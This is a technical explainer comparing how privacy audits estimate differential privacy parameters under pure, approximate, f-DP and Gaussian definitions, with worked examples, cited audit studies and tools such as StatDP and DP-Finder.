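# Auditing differential privacy under its pure, approximate, f-DP and Gaussian definitions: how the methods compare

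## What a privacy audit measures, and the four definitions it can test

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for algorithms that compute on personal data. Any output of such an algorithm would have been almost as likely without any one person's data. The guarantee requires randomness, usually noise added to the true answer, and researchers call the randomized algorithm a mechanism. A number, ε (epsilon), limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0 the output carries no information about any individual, and at ε = 1 one person's data can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. The US Census Bureau, Apple, Google and Microsoft have released data or products with differential privacy guarantees.

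A differential privacy guarantee normally rests on a proof that the privacy loss is at most ε. In a privacy audit, the auditor runs the mechanism, attacks its outputs, and uses the attack's success to calculate a lower bound on the privacy loss at a stated confidence level. The term "privacy auditing" can also refer to reviews of an organization's compliance processes or hands-on attacks on a running product, which Ted's blog post *Three kinds of "privacy auditing"* distinguishes from these experiments.

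The number that an audit produces depends on more than the attack. Differential privacy has several definitions, and the same attack results can give very different bounds under each. The four in question are pure ε-DP, approximate (ε, δ)-DP, f-DP and μ-Gaussian DP. (Rényi DP, a further definition that measures privacy by a family of divergences between distributions, is outside the comparison.)

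### Why anyone audits

Algorithms with privacy proofs still need auditing, mostly because their implementations can have bugs. A correct proof doesn't cover code that implements something else, and these mistakes are hard to notice because a program that adds too little noise still runs normally and gives more accurate answers. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) checked 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that weaken the libraries' theoretical guarantees. Its method instruments the code and replays it on neighboring datasets with the same random numbers. This takes less computation than attacking the final output and identifies the faulty line, but it requires source code that an outside auditor may not have.

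The other reason is that a proof may be correct but loose. The standard analysis of private model training assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step, although most developers release only the final one. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes a conjecture that this analysis overstates the real leakage. An audit can test such a conjecture. If an attack comes close to the proved bound, nobody can tighten the bound by much, at least against that attacker.

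### How an audit runs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) describes the common auditing procedure as a game. An attacker chooses a dataset and a canary, which is a record or gradient that the auditor plants to see whether anyone can detect it. A challenger runs the mechanism repeatedly, sometimes with the canary and sometimes without, and gives the attacker the outputs. The attacker reduces each output to a score or a guess about the canary. An evaluation function then turns the scores or guesses into a privacy parameter with a confidence level. One-run audits replace the repeated runs with a single run that contains many canaries.

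A case from 2022 that shows every step involves a variant of DP-SGD, the usual method for training neural networks privately. Martin Abadi and colleagues described DP-SGD in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary stochastic gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters using the gradient of its error on a batch of examples. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient for each example, clips any gradient whose norm exceeds a fixed limit C, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum before each update. Clipping limits the sensitivity, the largest change that one person's data can make to the sum before noise is added, and the noise is scaled to that limit. Each update also uses a random sample of the data, and this sub-sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee.

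Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, audited a variant called Backpropagation Clipping, whose developers claimed ε = 0.21 at δ = 10^-5 on the MNIST set of handwritten digits. The auditors used one mislabeled digit as the canary. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without it, and guessed "present" whenever a model's loss on the canary was below 2.64. To avoid bias, they chose the canary and the threshold using earlier models that they left out of the count. The guess was right for 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and wrong for 174 of those trained without it. Allowing for chance, those counts imply ε > 2.79, more than ten times the claim. The code had divided the sensitivity by the batch size, which the clipping already accounted for, so the noise was too small by a factor of the batch size. Training 1,000 models would have been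 enough to refute the claim with 99% confidence, and would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

Audits allow for chance by using the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to put limits on a probability from the number of successes in a fixed number of independent trials. The upper limit is the largest probability at which a count as low as the observed one would still be reasonably likely, and the lower limit is the smallest at which a count as high would be. If an attack produces no false positives in 1,000 runs, its true false-positive rate could still be about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an attack with one lucky hit and no false positives. Without these limits, the ratio of the hit rate to the false-positive rate is infinite, and so is the apparent ε. In their own audit, they replaced the 174 observed false positives with an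 upper limit of 274 and the 4,922 hits with a lower limit of 4,491 before computing ε.

### Privacy as a limit on guessing

The attack above is a hypothesis test. One dataset lacks a certain record and an adjacent dataset contains it; the attacker sees one output and must say which dataset produced it. The false positive rate, α, is how often the attacker says "present" when the record was absent, and the false negative rate, β, is how often the attacker says "absent" when it was present. An attacker who ignores the output and guesses at random gets β = 1 - α. Every definition of differential privacy limits how far below 1 - α any attacker can push β, whatever the attacker's computing power or side knowledge.

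**Pure ε-DP.** No set of outputs may be more than e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on an adjacent one. Take the set of outputs on which the attacker answers "present". Its probability is 1 - β with the record in and α with the record out, so 1 - β ≤ e^ε α. The outputs on which the attacker answers "absent" give, in the same way, 1 - α ≤ e^ε β. Together:

β ≥ max{1 - e^ε α, e^-ε (1 - α)}

At ε = 1, an attacker who tolerates 5% false positives can detect the record at most 13.6% of the time. The graph of this limit, with β plotted against α, is two straight segments that meet where both error rates equal 1/(1 + e^ε).

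Randomized response lies exactly on this limit. The mechanism reports a person's yes-or-no answer truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1 the reported answer is true 73.1% of the time, so an attacker who accepts it as true has both error rates at 26.9%, which is the corner of the limit. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density proportional to e^(-|x|/b) to a numerical answer, where b is the sensitivity divided by ε. With sensitivity 1 and b = 1, it satisfies 1-DP but not ε-DP for any smaller ε. Its curve meets the limit only towards the two ends, and the best attacker with equal error rates has both at 30.3%. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the general point that a mechanism reaches the limit when it uses its entire privacy budget to reveal one person's information. Most mechanisms spread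 the budget more widely.

**Approximate (ε, δ)-DP.** This definition adds a small constant to the inequality: the probability of any set of outputs on one dataset is at most e^ε times its probability on the other, plus δ. The same two steps give the limit β ≥ f(α), with

f(α) = max{0, 1 - δ - e^ε α, e^-ε (1 - δ - α)}

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that these inequalities are equivalent to the definition, extending Wasserman and Zhou's result for δ = 0. The graph still consists of straight segments, but it starts at 1 - δ instead of 1. An attacker may therefore detect the record with probability δ without ever making a false accusation.

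δ is only roughly the probability that the ε guarantee fails, though many papers describe it that way. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probabilities on the two datasets. Balle and Wang (2018) show in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that (ε, δ)-DP holds if this loss exceeds ε with probability at most δ, but that this condition is not necessary. The exact condition subtracts a second term from that probability, which can make the resulting δ several times smaller.

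**f-DP.** *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) removed the restriction to straight lines. For two output distributions P and Q, the trade-off function T(P, Q) gives the lowest false negative rate an attacker can achieve at each false positive rate. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, an attacker achieves this rate by comparing the output's likelihood under P and under Q and answering "present" when the ratio passes a threshold. A mechanism is f-DP if its trade-off function lies on or above the curve f for every pair of adjacent datasets. The curve f can be any convex, continuous, non-increasing function with f(α) ≤ 1 - α. Pure and approximate DP are special cases, with f in the forms above.

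The trade-off curve captures everything about how distinguishable two distributions are. David Blackwell proved in the 1950s that if one pair's curve lies on or below another's, some random processing of the first pair's outputs reproduces the second pair exactly. A lower curve therefore means less privacy in every respect.

**μ-Gaussian DP.** Here the limiting curve belongs to one particular test, that of telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1, after a single draw. The best attacker answers "present" above some threshold t. The false positive rate is 1 - Φ(t), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the false negative rate is Φ(t - μ). Eliminating t gives

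f(α) = Φ(Φ^-1(1 - α) - μ)

This curve is smooth and has infinite slope at (0, 1). Dong and colleagues consider privacy reasonable for μ up to 0.5, borderline at 1 and almost absent at 3.

The Gaussian definition exactly describes the Gaussian mechanism, which adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to a numerical answer. On adjacent datasets, the mechanism's outputs follow two normal distributions whose means differ by at most the sensitivity. Dividing the outputs by σ gives the attacker the test in the definition, with μ equal to the sensitivity divided by σ.

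### The running example, and moving between definitions

The Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity 1 and σ = 1 is simple enough to work out in full, and it serves as the running example from here on. It satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = 1. It satisfies pure DP for no finite ε: at an output y the log-likelihood ratio is y - 1/2, and y can be arbitrarily large. For approximate DP there is an exact conversion, which Balle and Wang derived and Dong and colleagues restated for μ. A mechanism is μ-Gaussian DP if and only if it is (ε, δ(ε))-DP for every ε ≥ 0, with

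δ(ε) = Φ(-ε/μ + μ/2) - e^ε Φ(-ε/μ - μ/2)

At μ = 1, this gives δ ≈ 0.127 for ε = 1, 0.021 for ε = 2, and 0.000047 for ε = 4. It reaches δ = 10^-5 at ε ≈ 4.377. The privacy loss exceeds that ε with a probability of about 5 in 100,000, or about five times δ, so "failure probability" is only a loose description of δ.

Geometrically, each (ε, δ) pair supplies two straight lines that touch the curve from below, and the curve is the upper edge of all such lines together. The same holds for any f-DP guarantee with a symmetric curve. One pair alone gives a poor picture of the rest:

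| False positive rate | Lowest false negative rate, μ = 1 | Lowest false negative rate guaranteed by ε = 4.377, δ = 10^-5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.2% | 92.0% |
| 1% | 90.8% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 61.1% | 1.1% |
| 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.9% |

Both columns are correct for the mechanism, but someone who knows only the (ε, δ) pair must allow for an attack that detects 98.9% of records at a 10% false positive rate, when the best real attack detects 38.9%. The line for this pair touches the true curve at a false positive rate of about one in 1.9 million, which suggests why an auditor needs so many runs to reach ε = 4.37 directly from error rates.

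Pure ε-DP implies Gaussian DP with μ = 2Φ^-1(e^ε/(1 + e^ε)), which is about 1.23 when ε = 1. This holds because the Gaussian curve through the corner of the ε-DP curve is convex and so stays below both of the straight segments that meet there. A single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero implies no finite μ, because it allows some detection at a false positive rate of zero and the Gaussian curve allows none. An auditor who reports μ for a mechanism known only through such a pair has therefore made an additional assumption about the mechanism.

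### Which datasets count as adjacent

None of the four definitions specifies what it means for two datasets to differ in one person's data. Under add-or-remove adjacency, one dataset has a record that the other lacks. Under replacement (also called substitution or edit adjacency), both have the same size and one record differs. Under zero-out adjacency, a blank record replaces a real one, and in DP-SGD the blank record contributes a gradient of zero. According to *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025), zero-out is appealing because it means nearly the same as add-or-remove, which matches a person's choice to opt out of training, but keeps the two datasets the same size.

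Replacement amounts to a removal plus an addition, and *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) calls a guarantee under it roughly twice as strong at the same ε. The factor can be larger. Suppose the running example releases a noisy sum of values between -1 and 1. Removing a value changes the sum by at most 1, so μ = 1. Replacing -1 with 1 changes it by 2, so μ = 2, and at δ = 10^-5 the conversion gives ε ≈ 10.0, well over twice the 4.37 for removal. A general rule in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) converts (ε, δ) under zero-out into (2ε, δ(1 + e^ε)) under replacement. Here it gives ε ≈ 8.75, but at a δ about 80 times larger.

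An auditor who confuses adjacency rules can appear to refute a correct guarantee. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan and Honkela (2025) built attacks for replacement adjacency. Their results were inconsistent with the guarantees that developers report under add-or-remove adjacency but agreed with the guarantee computed for replacement, so the mismatch was not due to a bug in the code. The distinction matters most when the secret is an attribute of a record, such as its label, rather than the record's presence in the dataset.

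### Three things called tight

Papers on auditing use "tight" to describe proofs, audits and definitions, and they often switch between these meanings within a single argument.

A proof is tight when no smaller parameter would be true. The older textbook analysis of the Gaussian mechanism sets σ to the sensitivity times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, and holds only for ε below 1. Balle and Wang replaced it with the exact condition given by the conversion above, and found that their calibration removes at least a third of the noise variance. In the running example, the older formula would give ε ≈ 4.84 instead of the true 4.37, though its proof does not cover values that large. At large enough ε, the formula adds too little noise, because it shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/ε, while Balle and Wang show that the noise may shrink no faster than 1/√ε. *SnapAudit* (2025) tested the formula at a nominal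 ε of 16 in a system where a language model answers from private examples in its prompt, and measured a privacy loss of 17.34.

An audit is tight when its lower bound comes close to the proved upper bound. Annamalai and colleagues use a stricter formal definition, which requires that the audit never underestimate the true parameter. No audit with a finite number of runs and a valid confidence interval can quite meet that requirement, so closeness is the useful standard.

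A definition is tight for a mechanism when its limiting curve follows the mechanism's own trade-off curve. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) measure the mismatch as how far the true curve must shift down and to the left until no part of it lies above the reported one. For the Laplace mechanism with ε = 1, the mismatch under pure DP is 3.43 percentage points, which is the gap between the 30.3% and 26.9% error rates found earlier. For one published DP-SGD training run, the mismatch is 21.7 points for an (ε, δ) pair at δ = 10^-5 and 0.10 for Gaussian DP. Gaussian DP fits the Laplace mechanism slightly worse than pure DP does, at 3.70 points, so it is not the tightest definition for every mechanism. Gomez and colleagues also warn against comparing ε across different values of δ, because a mechanism with ε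 = 8 at δ = 10^-9 can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^-5.

A guarantee can easily have some of the three properties without the others. In the running example, (4.377, 10^-5) is tight, meaning that no smaller ε holds at that δ, but it fits the curve badly. Because the guarantee is tight, a loose proof can't explain the gap when an audit of this mechanism returns only ε ≥ 1. The attack may be weak, there may be too few runs, or the evaluation function may use a definition whose limit the mechanism approaches only at error rates too low to observe.

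### Why an audit can refute but never certify

A guarantee covers every pair of adjacent datasets and every attack, but an audit tests only one or a few pairs, with attacks the auditor thought of. A single attack that does better than the guarantee allows is enough to refute it. Annamalai and colleagues illustrate this by testing the σ = 1 Gaussian mechanism against a false claim of (1, 10^-5)-DP. At a 10% false positive rate, that claim allows a detection rate of at most 27.2%, but the best attack on the mechanism reaches 38.9%.

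A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The confidence level applies to the lower bound and measures how unlikely it is that chance inflated it, so it doesn't cover datasets and attacks that nobody tried. Annamalai and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that an auditor's failure can assure programmers, at some level of confidence, that the implementation meets its guarantee. Tramèr and colleagues are more careful, and note that if their chosen digit had failed to refute the claim, the failure would not have confirmed the model's privacy. Some bugs are also undetectable at particular settings. According to *SnapAudit*, a common mistake is to confuse the variance of the noise with its standard deviation. The two are equal at σ = 1, so no attack on the running example could reveal the mistake, but at σ = 0.5 the same code would add half the noise it should.

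In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) studied how many runs a tester needs to accept private algorithms and reject clearly non-private ones, each with probability at least two-thirds. For pure DP, no finite number is enough if the tester knows nothing about the algorithm's workings. Suppose a mechanism behaves perfectly except that it prints a person's record once in a trillion runs. Its ε is infinite, but for any fixed number of runs, a failure like this can be rare enough to go undetected. Approximate DP tolerates such failures when they are rarer than δ, so a finite number of runs is enough, but the number needed on each dataset grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs.

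Gilbert and McMillan also proved a result that applies to all the definitions they studied, even when the tester has a full but untrusted description of the algorithm. If some number of runs per dataset is enough to verify a guarantee, then for every algorithm that clearly violates it, the same number of runs is enough to tell some pair of adjacent datasets apart. Strong privacy guarantees are meant to make telling such datasets apart require many runs, so a guarantee that can be verified with few runs cannot be strong.

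## Audits for pure ε-DP: finding the output whose probabilities differ most

Gilbert and McMillan's impossibility result for pure DP applies to a tester who knows nothing about the algorithm. In practice, many mechanisms leak information through outputs that occur often, so a few thousand runs are enough to measure ε closely.

For a set of outputs E and adjacent datasets D and D', rearranging the definition of pure ε-DP gives the evaluation function for these audits:

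ε ≥ ln( P[M(D) in E] / P[M(D') in E] )

Every choice of E, which papers call an event, gives a lower bound on ε, and the auditor looks for the E that gives the largest. If an attacker answers "present" whenever the output falls in E, the ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate. As in the audit of Backpropagation Clipping, the auditor divides a lower confidence limit on the detection rate by an upper confidence limit on the false positive rate.

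An audit must use separate runs to choose the event E and to measure its probability ratio, because some of the thousands of candidate events will show large ratios by chance, even if the mechanism's output doesn't depend on its data.

### The Laplace mechanism, worked through

Suppose the true answer is 1 on D and 0 on D', and the mechanism adds Laplace noise of scale 1, which makes it exactly 1-DP. On D, the output is at least 1 half the time. On D', this requires noise of at least 1, which has probability 0.184. The natural logarithm of 0.5/0.184 is 1, so an audit can estimate the full ε from this common event.

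This threshold works because the likelihood ratio is the same, e, at every output from 1 upwards. Raising the threshold to 3 leaves the ratio at e but makes the event much rarer, with probabilities of 6.8% and 2.5%. Lowering it to 0.5 includes outputs with smaller ratios, so the logarithm of the overall ratio drops from 1 to 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 gives the most accurate guesses overall, but it is not the best one for this audit.

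The table shows the lower bound at 95% confidence when the counts match their expected values, using a 97.5% Clopper-Pearson limit on each probability. A Katz-log interval, which bounds the ratio of the probabilities directly, would give slightly higher bounds. The last column is for randomized response at ε = 1, where E is the answer "yes", which has probability 73.1% if the truth is yes and 26.9% if it is no.

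| Runs on each dataset | Laplace, output ≥ 1 | Laplace, output ≥ 3 | Randomized response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

These figures assume ideal Laplace noise. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the textbook method of sampling this noise leaves gaps among the possible floating-point outputs, and that an attacker can use the gaps to break the guarantee with a few queries. All four general-purpose systems then publicly available had this flaw. An audit that measures how often the output is at least 1 would still return a bound near 1, because such a wide interval averages over the gaps.

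### Searching for the event

For most algorithms, nobody can work out the best E by hand. *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2018) automated the search in a tool, StatDP. It starts from lists of five or ten query answers and changes them in fixed patterns, for example raising one answer by 1 and lowering the rest by 1. If the algorithm has other settings, such as a threshold, StatDP analyzes the source code to find values that keep the noise small and send the two executions down different branches.

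StatDP then runs the algorithm 100,000 times on each dataset in each candidate pair and counts how often each of a list of simple events occurs. The events are intervals when the output is a number, and when it is a list of categories they include events based on how many positions differ from the noise-free answer. StatDP selects the pair and event with the strongest evidence of a violation and tests them with 500,000 fresh runs per dataset.

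StatDP tests whether the event is more than e^ε times as likely on one dataset as on the other. It keeps each occurrence of the event on the first dataset with probability e^-ε and discards the rest. If the true ratio is exactly e^ε, the remaining count has the same distribution as the count on the second dataset, so StatDP can compare the two with Fisher's exact test, a standard test for two counts. Repeating this over a range of ε gives the largest value that the test rejects.

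The hardest cases for StatDP were variants of the Sparse Vector Technique. This algorithm adds noise to a threshold and to the answers to a series of queries, and reports only whether each noisy answer is above the noisy threshold. It stops after N "above" results. "Below" results use none of the privacy budget, which makes the technique attractive and its proofs easy to get wrong. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) proved by hand that one published generalization does not satisfy ε-DP for any finite ε.

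One broken variant adds no noise to the answers. If ten answers are all equal, any threshold puts all ten on the same side. If an adjacent dataset lowers five of them and raises the other five, the threshold can fall between the two groups and produce a mixed result, which was impossible with the first dataset. Ding and colleagues tested this variant on such a pair of datasets and rejected every ε they tried, up to 2.2.

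The method came close to the true ε of another variant, whose noise fails to grow with N. With N = 1, this variant's true ε is 1.75 times the claimed value. For claims of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.5, the true values are 0.35, 1.225 and 2.625, and the method ruled out values up to about 0.3, 1.1 and 2.3. The evidence was weakest for a variant that prints the noisy answer itself when it is above the threshold. Its violations are rare, and the event that exposed them was nine "below" results followed by a number between -2.4 and 2.4.

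StatDP also tested a histogram program that used noise of scale ε instead of 1/ε. At a claimed ε of 1.5, this mistake makes the program more private than claimed, with a true ε of 0.67, so an audit correctly finds no violation despite the bug.

Bichsel, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *DP-Finder*, replaced the fixed patterns with numerical optimization over both datasets and the event together:

1. DP-Finder picks a random pair of adjacent datasets and an event, and draws at least 2,000 sets of noise values. It applies the same noise to both datasets, so that much of the sampling error cancels in the ratio.
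2. It replaces each yes-or-no test in the program with a steep but smooth function. The estimated log-ratio then has a gradient that a standard optimizer can climb.
3. After 50 such searches, it takes the best result and computes the two probabilities exactly with a symbolic solver.

The exact calculation leaves no statistical error in the final bound, but the method needs the source code, a known limit on every loop, and noise that doesn't depend on the data. For Noisy Max, which adds noise to several counts and reports which is largest, DP-Finder showed that ε is at least 0.099, close to the proved upper bound of 0.1. For AboveThreshold, a simplified Sparse Vector without the stopping rule, it found a lower bound of only 0.173, against a proved upper bound of 0.45. Bichsel and colleagues left open whether the proved bound was too high or the search had missed a larger violation. Most of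 the gap came from the proof. The algorithm adds noise of scale 20 to four answers that each change by at most 1, which guarantees ε = 4/20 = 0.2, and comparing the noisy answers with a noisy threshold cannot weaken that guarantee.

In 2021 Bichsel and others published DP-Sniper, which trains a classifier to predict which dataset produced an output and takes E to be the outputs it classifies with the most confidence. DP-Sniper doesn't need the mechanism's source code, but it finds the best event only if the classifier is flexible enough to represent it. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), the paper behind a Google auditing library, reports that DP-Sniper never finished running on the mechanisms tested there.

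### Estimating the distributions instead

An auditor doesn't have to choose an event. The ratio for any event E is a weighted average of the likelihood ratios at the individual outputs in E, so it can't exceed the largest of them. Askin, Kutta and Dette (2021), in *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy*, proved that the largest ratio over all events equals the largest likelihood ratio at any single output. For a given pair of datasets, ε is therefore the maximum over single outputs y of |ln p(y) - ln p'(y)|, where p and p' are the two output densities (or probabilities, if the outputs are discrete).

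Their method estimates both densities from 20,000 runs on each dataset, using kernel density estimation (a smoothed histogram) for continuous outputs. It raises very small estimates to a floor, because a small error in a density near zero causes a large one in its logarithm. It then finds the output with the largest estimated difference within a region the auditor has chosen, and repeats this for ten pairs of datasets. Finally, it runs the mechanism 50,000 more times on each dataset in the worst pair and computes a confidence bound for the difference at that pair's worst output. Sparse Vector needed 100,000 runs in the first stage and 500,000 in the second because some of its outputs are rare.

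Over 1,000 repetitions on each of six correct algorithms, the lower bounds mostly fell just below the true ε, and their confidence level was close to the intended 95%. The method also detected two broken Sparse Vector variants, although for one of them the bound sometimes fell below the claimed ε when that was 0.2. An audit took less than a minute on a desktop computer. For the simpler algorithms, the method used about 0.05% of the runs that DP-Sniper's search would have needed.

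These savings depend on assumptions that event search doesn't make. The outputs must be either discrete or continuous with a reasonably smooth density, which rules out a Sparse Vector variant that mixes numbers with "below" results. The confidence level holds only approximately at any finite number of runs. The estimate also converges slowly when outputs have many dimensions. For a typical density in d dimensions, the error shrinks roughly as n^(-1/(2+d)), which is n^(-1/3) for a single number and n^(-1/12) for ten. The error for a fixed event shrinks as n^(-1/2) in any dimension.

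The choice of datasets matters as much as the choice of output. Askin and colleagues ran Noisy Max with ε = 1.5 on a database where all six counts were zero, and tried every adjacent database. The largest loss they found was only about half of ε. An auditor who started from that database would wrongly conclude that the proven bound was loose, because a different pair of databases has a loss equal to ε.

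### Where the method is tight, and where it has no target

For the Laplace mechanism and randomized response, the largest likelihood ratio occurs on outputs that the mechanism often produces on at least one of the datasets. The auditor can therefore bring the bound as close to ε as desired by running the mechanism enough times.

The number of runs needed rises steeply with ε, however, because the event becomes about e^ε times rarer on the other dataset. If an event never occurs in n runs, the 97.5% upper limit on its probability is about 3.7/n, so no event can give a bound above ln(n/3.7). That is 5.6 for 1,000 runs on each dataset and 10.2 for 100,000. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026), a paper on privacy guarantees for images, ran DP-Sniper on randomized response with ε = 32. The median bounds were 0.54, 1.96 and 3.12 with 60, 200 and 600 runs in total. The paper attributes these low values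 to the tool's settings and the small samples, not to the mechanism.

The Gaussian mechanism has a different problem. In the running example the log-likelihood ratio at output y is y - 1/2, which has no maximum:

| Event | Probability on D | Probability on D' | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output ≥ 1 | 50% | 15.9% | 1.15 |
| Output ≥ 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 1.94 |
| Output ≥ 3 | 2.3% | 0.13% | 2.82 |
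| Output ≥ 4 | 0.13% | 0.003% | 3.75 |

An auditor who picks the best threshold for the number of runs would typically certify about 1.4 with 1,000 runs on each dataset, 2.8 with 100,000 and 3.85 with ten million. All three are valid lower bounds on a pure-DP ε that is infinite, but they mainly reflect how many runs the auditor made. Density estimation has a similar problem because its result depends on which outputs the auditor searches. Between -3 and 4, the maximum is 3.5, and a wider region would give a larger one.

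### Recent audits, and events with δ above zero

Most event-based audits since 2018 have tried to handle outputs more complicated than a few numbers. Google's library, which Ribero Díaz (2024) describes in a post also titled *DP-Auditorium*, optimizes over functions of the output instead of counting outputs in bins, with δ set to zero for pure DP. The library also searches for datasets automatically, and it found most bugs after trying fewer than ten. For long pipelines, Cebere and colleagues offer a second tool that isolates the noise-adding components and tests each one statistically.

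*Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere, 2026) applied the method to algorithms that publish a synthetic version of a network. Graphs are too complex to search for events directly, so the toolkit first reduces each released graph to a single number, such as its edge count, and defines the event as that number passing a threshold.

They tested the released code of PrivDPR, which claims ε = 0.1 at δ = 10^-5 when one node's connections change. On six pairs of graphs, two of them taken from real social networks, the edge count gave lower bounds on ε above the claimed 0.1, at 99% confidence per test. Each test used 200 runs to choose the threshold and 200 to evaluate it. Tests using the maximum PageRank score (a measure of a node's importance) found no violation on one synthetic pair, and tests using the maximum degree found none on one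 of the real networks.

Since PrivDPR claims approximate DP, the toolkit uses ln((a - δ)/b), where a is the lower limit on the event's probability on one graph and b is the upper limit on the other. Bichsel and colleagues had already given the same extension for DP-Finder. With a few hundred runs, subtracting a δ of 10^-5 makes almost no difference. For the Gaussian mechanism, however, the subtraction rules out events with probability below δ, which lowers the largest achievable value in the running example from infinity to 4.37.

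## Audits for approximate (ε, δ)-DP: from error rates to ε at a fixed δ

The standard audit for approximate DP subtracts δ from an event's probability and also uses the outputs outside the event, on which the attacker answers "absent".

### From two error rates to ε

Write FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate. Any attack on an (ε, δ)-DP mechanism must satisfy both of these inequalities, which rearrange the limit that Kairouz and colleagues proved:

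e^ε FPR + FNR ≥ 1 - δ

FPR + e^ε FNR ≥ 1 - δ

The error rates that satisfy them form the mechanism's privacy region. (The region has two further sides, which exclude attacks that are wrong too often, but an auditor can reverse the answers of such an attack and use the two inequalities above.) Solving each inequality for ε gives the evaluation function:

ε ≥ max{ ln((1 - δ - FNR)/FPR), ln((1 - δ - FPR)/FNR) }

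The first term is the event formula from the audits of pure DP, because 1 - FNR is the detection rate. The second term needs no extra runs and is larger whenever the attack makes more false positives than false negatives. Suppose an attacker answers "present" on 80% of runs with the record and 40% of runs without it. With δ = 0, the first term is ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.69. The attacker answers "absent" on 60% of runs without the record and 20% of runs with it, so the second term is ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10.

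Both terms fall as either error rate rises, so the auditor replaces each error rate with an upper confidence limit. If each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, the resulting bound on ε holds with at least 95%.

### How the method developed

Before 2020, some audits of private training used only the attacker's overall accuracy. Under pure ε-DP, an attacker who faces the two datasets equally often is right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, so the accuracy implies a lower bound on ε. But accuracy combines false positives and false negatives into one number. An attack that rarely answers "present" but is nearly always right when it does can have an accuracy close to 50%, even though its separate error rates imply a large lower bound on ε.

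Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, estimated the two probabilities separately. They put k copies of a poisoned example into the training data and trained 500 models with the copies and 500 without to choose a threshold. They then trained 500 more of each to measure how well the attack worked. Changing k records can multiply the privacy loss by k, so they divided the resulting lower bound on ε by k. Extra copies therefore make the attack easier but reduce the largest lower bound it can give. With 500 models on each side and 99% confidence, a flawless attack gives a lower bound of 4.54 for one copy and 0.57 for eight.

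Jagielski and colleagues set δ to zero in the main version of their procedure. They pointed out that a mechanism could fail ε-DP in such a test and still satisfy (ε/2, δ)-DP for a very small δ. This made little difference to their results because none of their measured probabilities was close to zero. For δ above zero, they gave a polynomial in e^ε that an auditor solves numerically. With a single copy, the polynomial can be factored, and its solution is the first term of the formula above.

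Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, put the method in its standard form. The two datasets differ in one example, δ is fixed in advance, and ε is the larger of the two terms. (The paper prints the inequalities for the privacy region with the sign reversed, but its formula for ε is correct.) In one of their tests, on a model trained with a guarantee of ε = 4 at δ = 10^-5, the attack had a detection rate of 1.7% and a false positive rate of 0.2% over 1,000 trials. The measured rates give ε = 2.14, but using confidence limits lowers the bound to 0.31. Most of this drop comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, because two false positives in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 0.7%. A stronger attack, on a dataset built to suit it, raised the bound to 3.6.

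### The running example at the midpoint and in the tail

In the running example, a threshold of 0.5, the midpoint between the mean outputs with and without the record, gives the most accurate guesses. Both error rates are then 30.9%, and the formula gives ln(0.691/0.309) = 0.81. More runs cannot raise this value to the true ε of 4.377, because it is already computed from the exact error rates.

To reach 4.377, the attacker must answer "present" only for outputs that are more than e^4.377 times as likely with the record as without it. Adding any other output to the event lowers the bound. The log-likelihood ratio at output y is y - 1/2, so the best threshold is 4.877:

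| Threshold | Detections per million runs | False positives per million runs | Bound on ε at δ = 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 691,462 | 308,538 | 0.81 |
| 4.5 | 233 | 3.4 | 4.18 |
| 4.877 | 53 | 0.54 | 4.377 |
| 5.2 | 13 | 0.10 | 3.51 |
| 5.3 | 8.5 | 0.06 | none |

The bound falls slowly as the threshold drops below its best value and quickly as it rises above it, so an auditor who isn't sure of the best value is safer guessing low. At a threshold of 5.3, the detection rate is less than δ, so the numerator in the formula is negative and the attack gives no useful lower bound on ε.

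Each threshold is the best one for a single value of ε, and the midpoint is best for ε = 0. At ε = 0, the midpoint attack gives a lower bound on δ of 0.383, which equals the mechanism's true δ at that ε. The attack therefore measures a correct point on the privacy curve, but one far from the point the developer reports.

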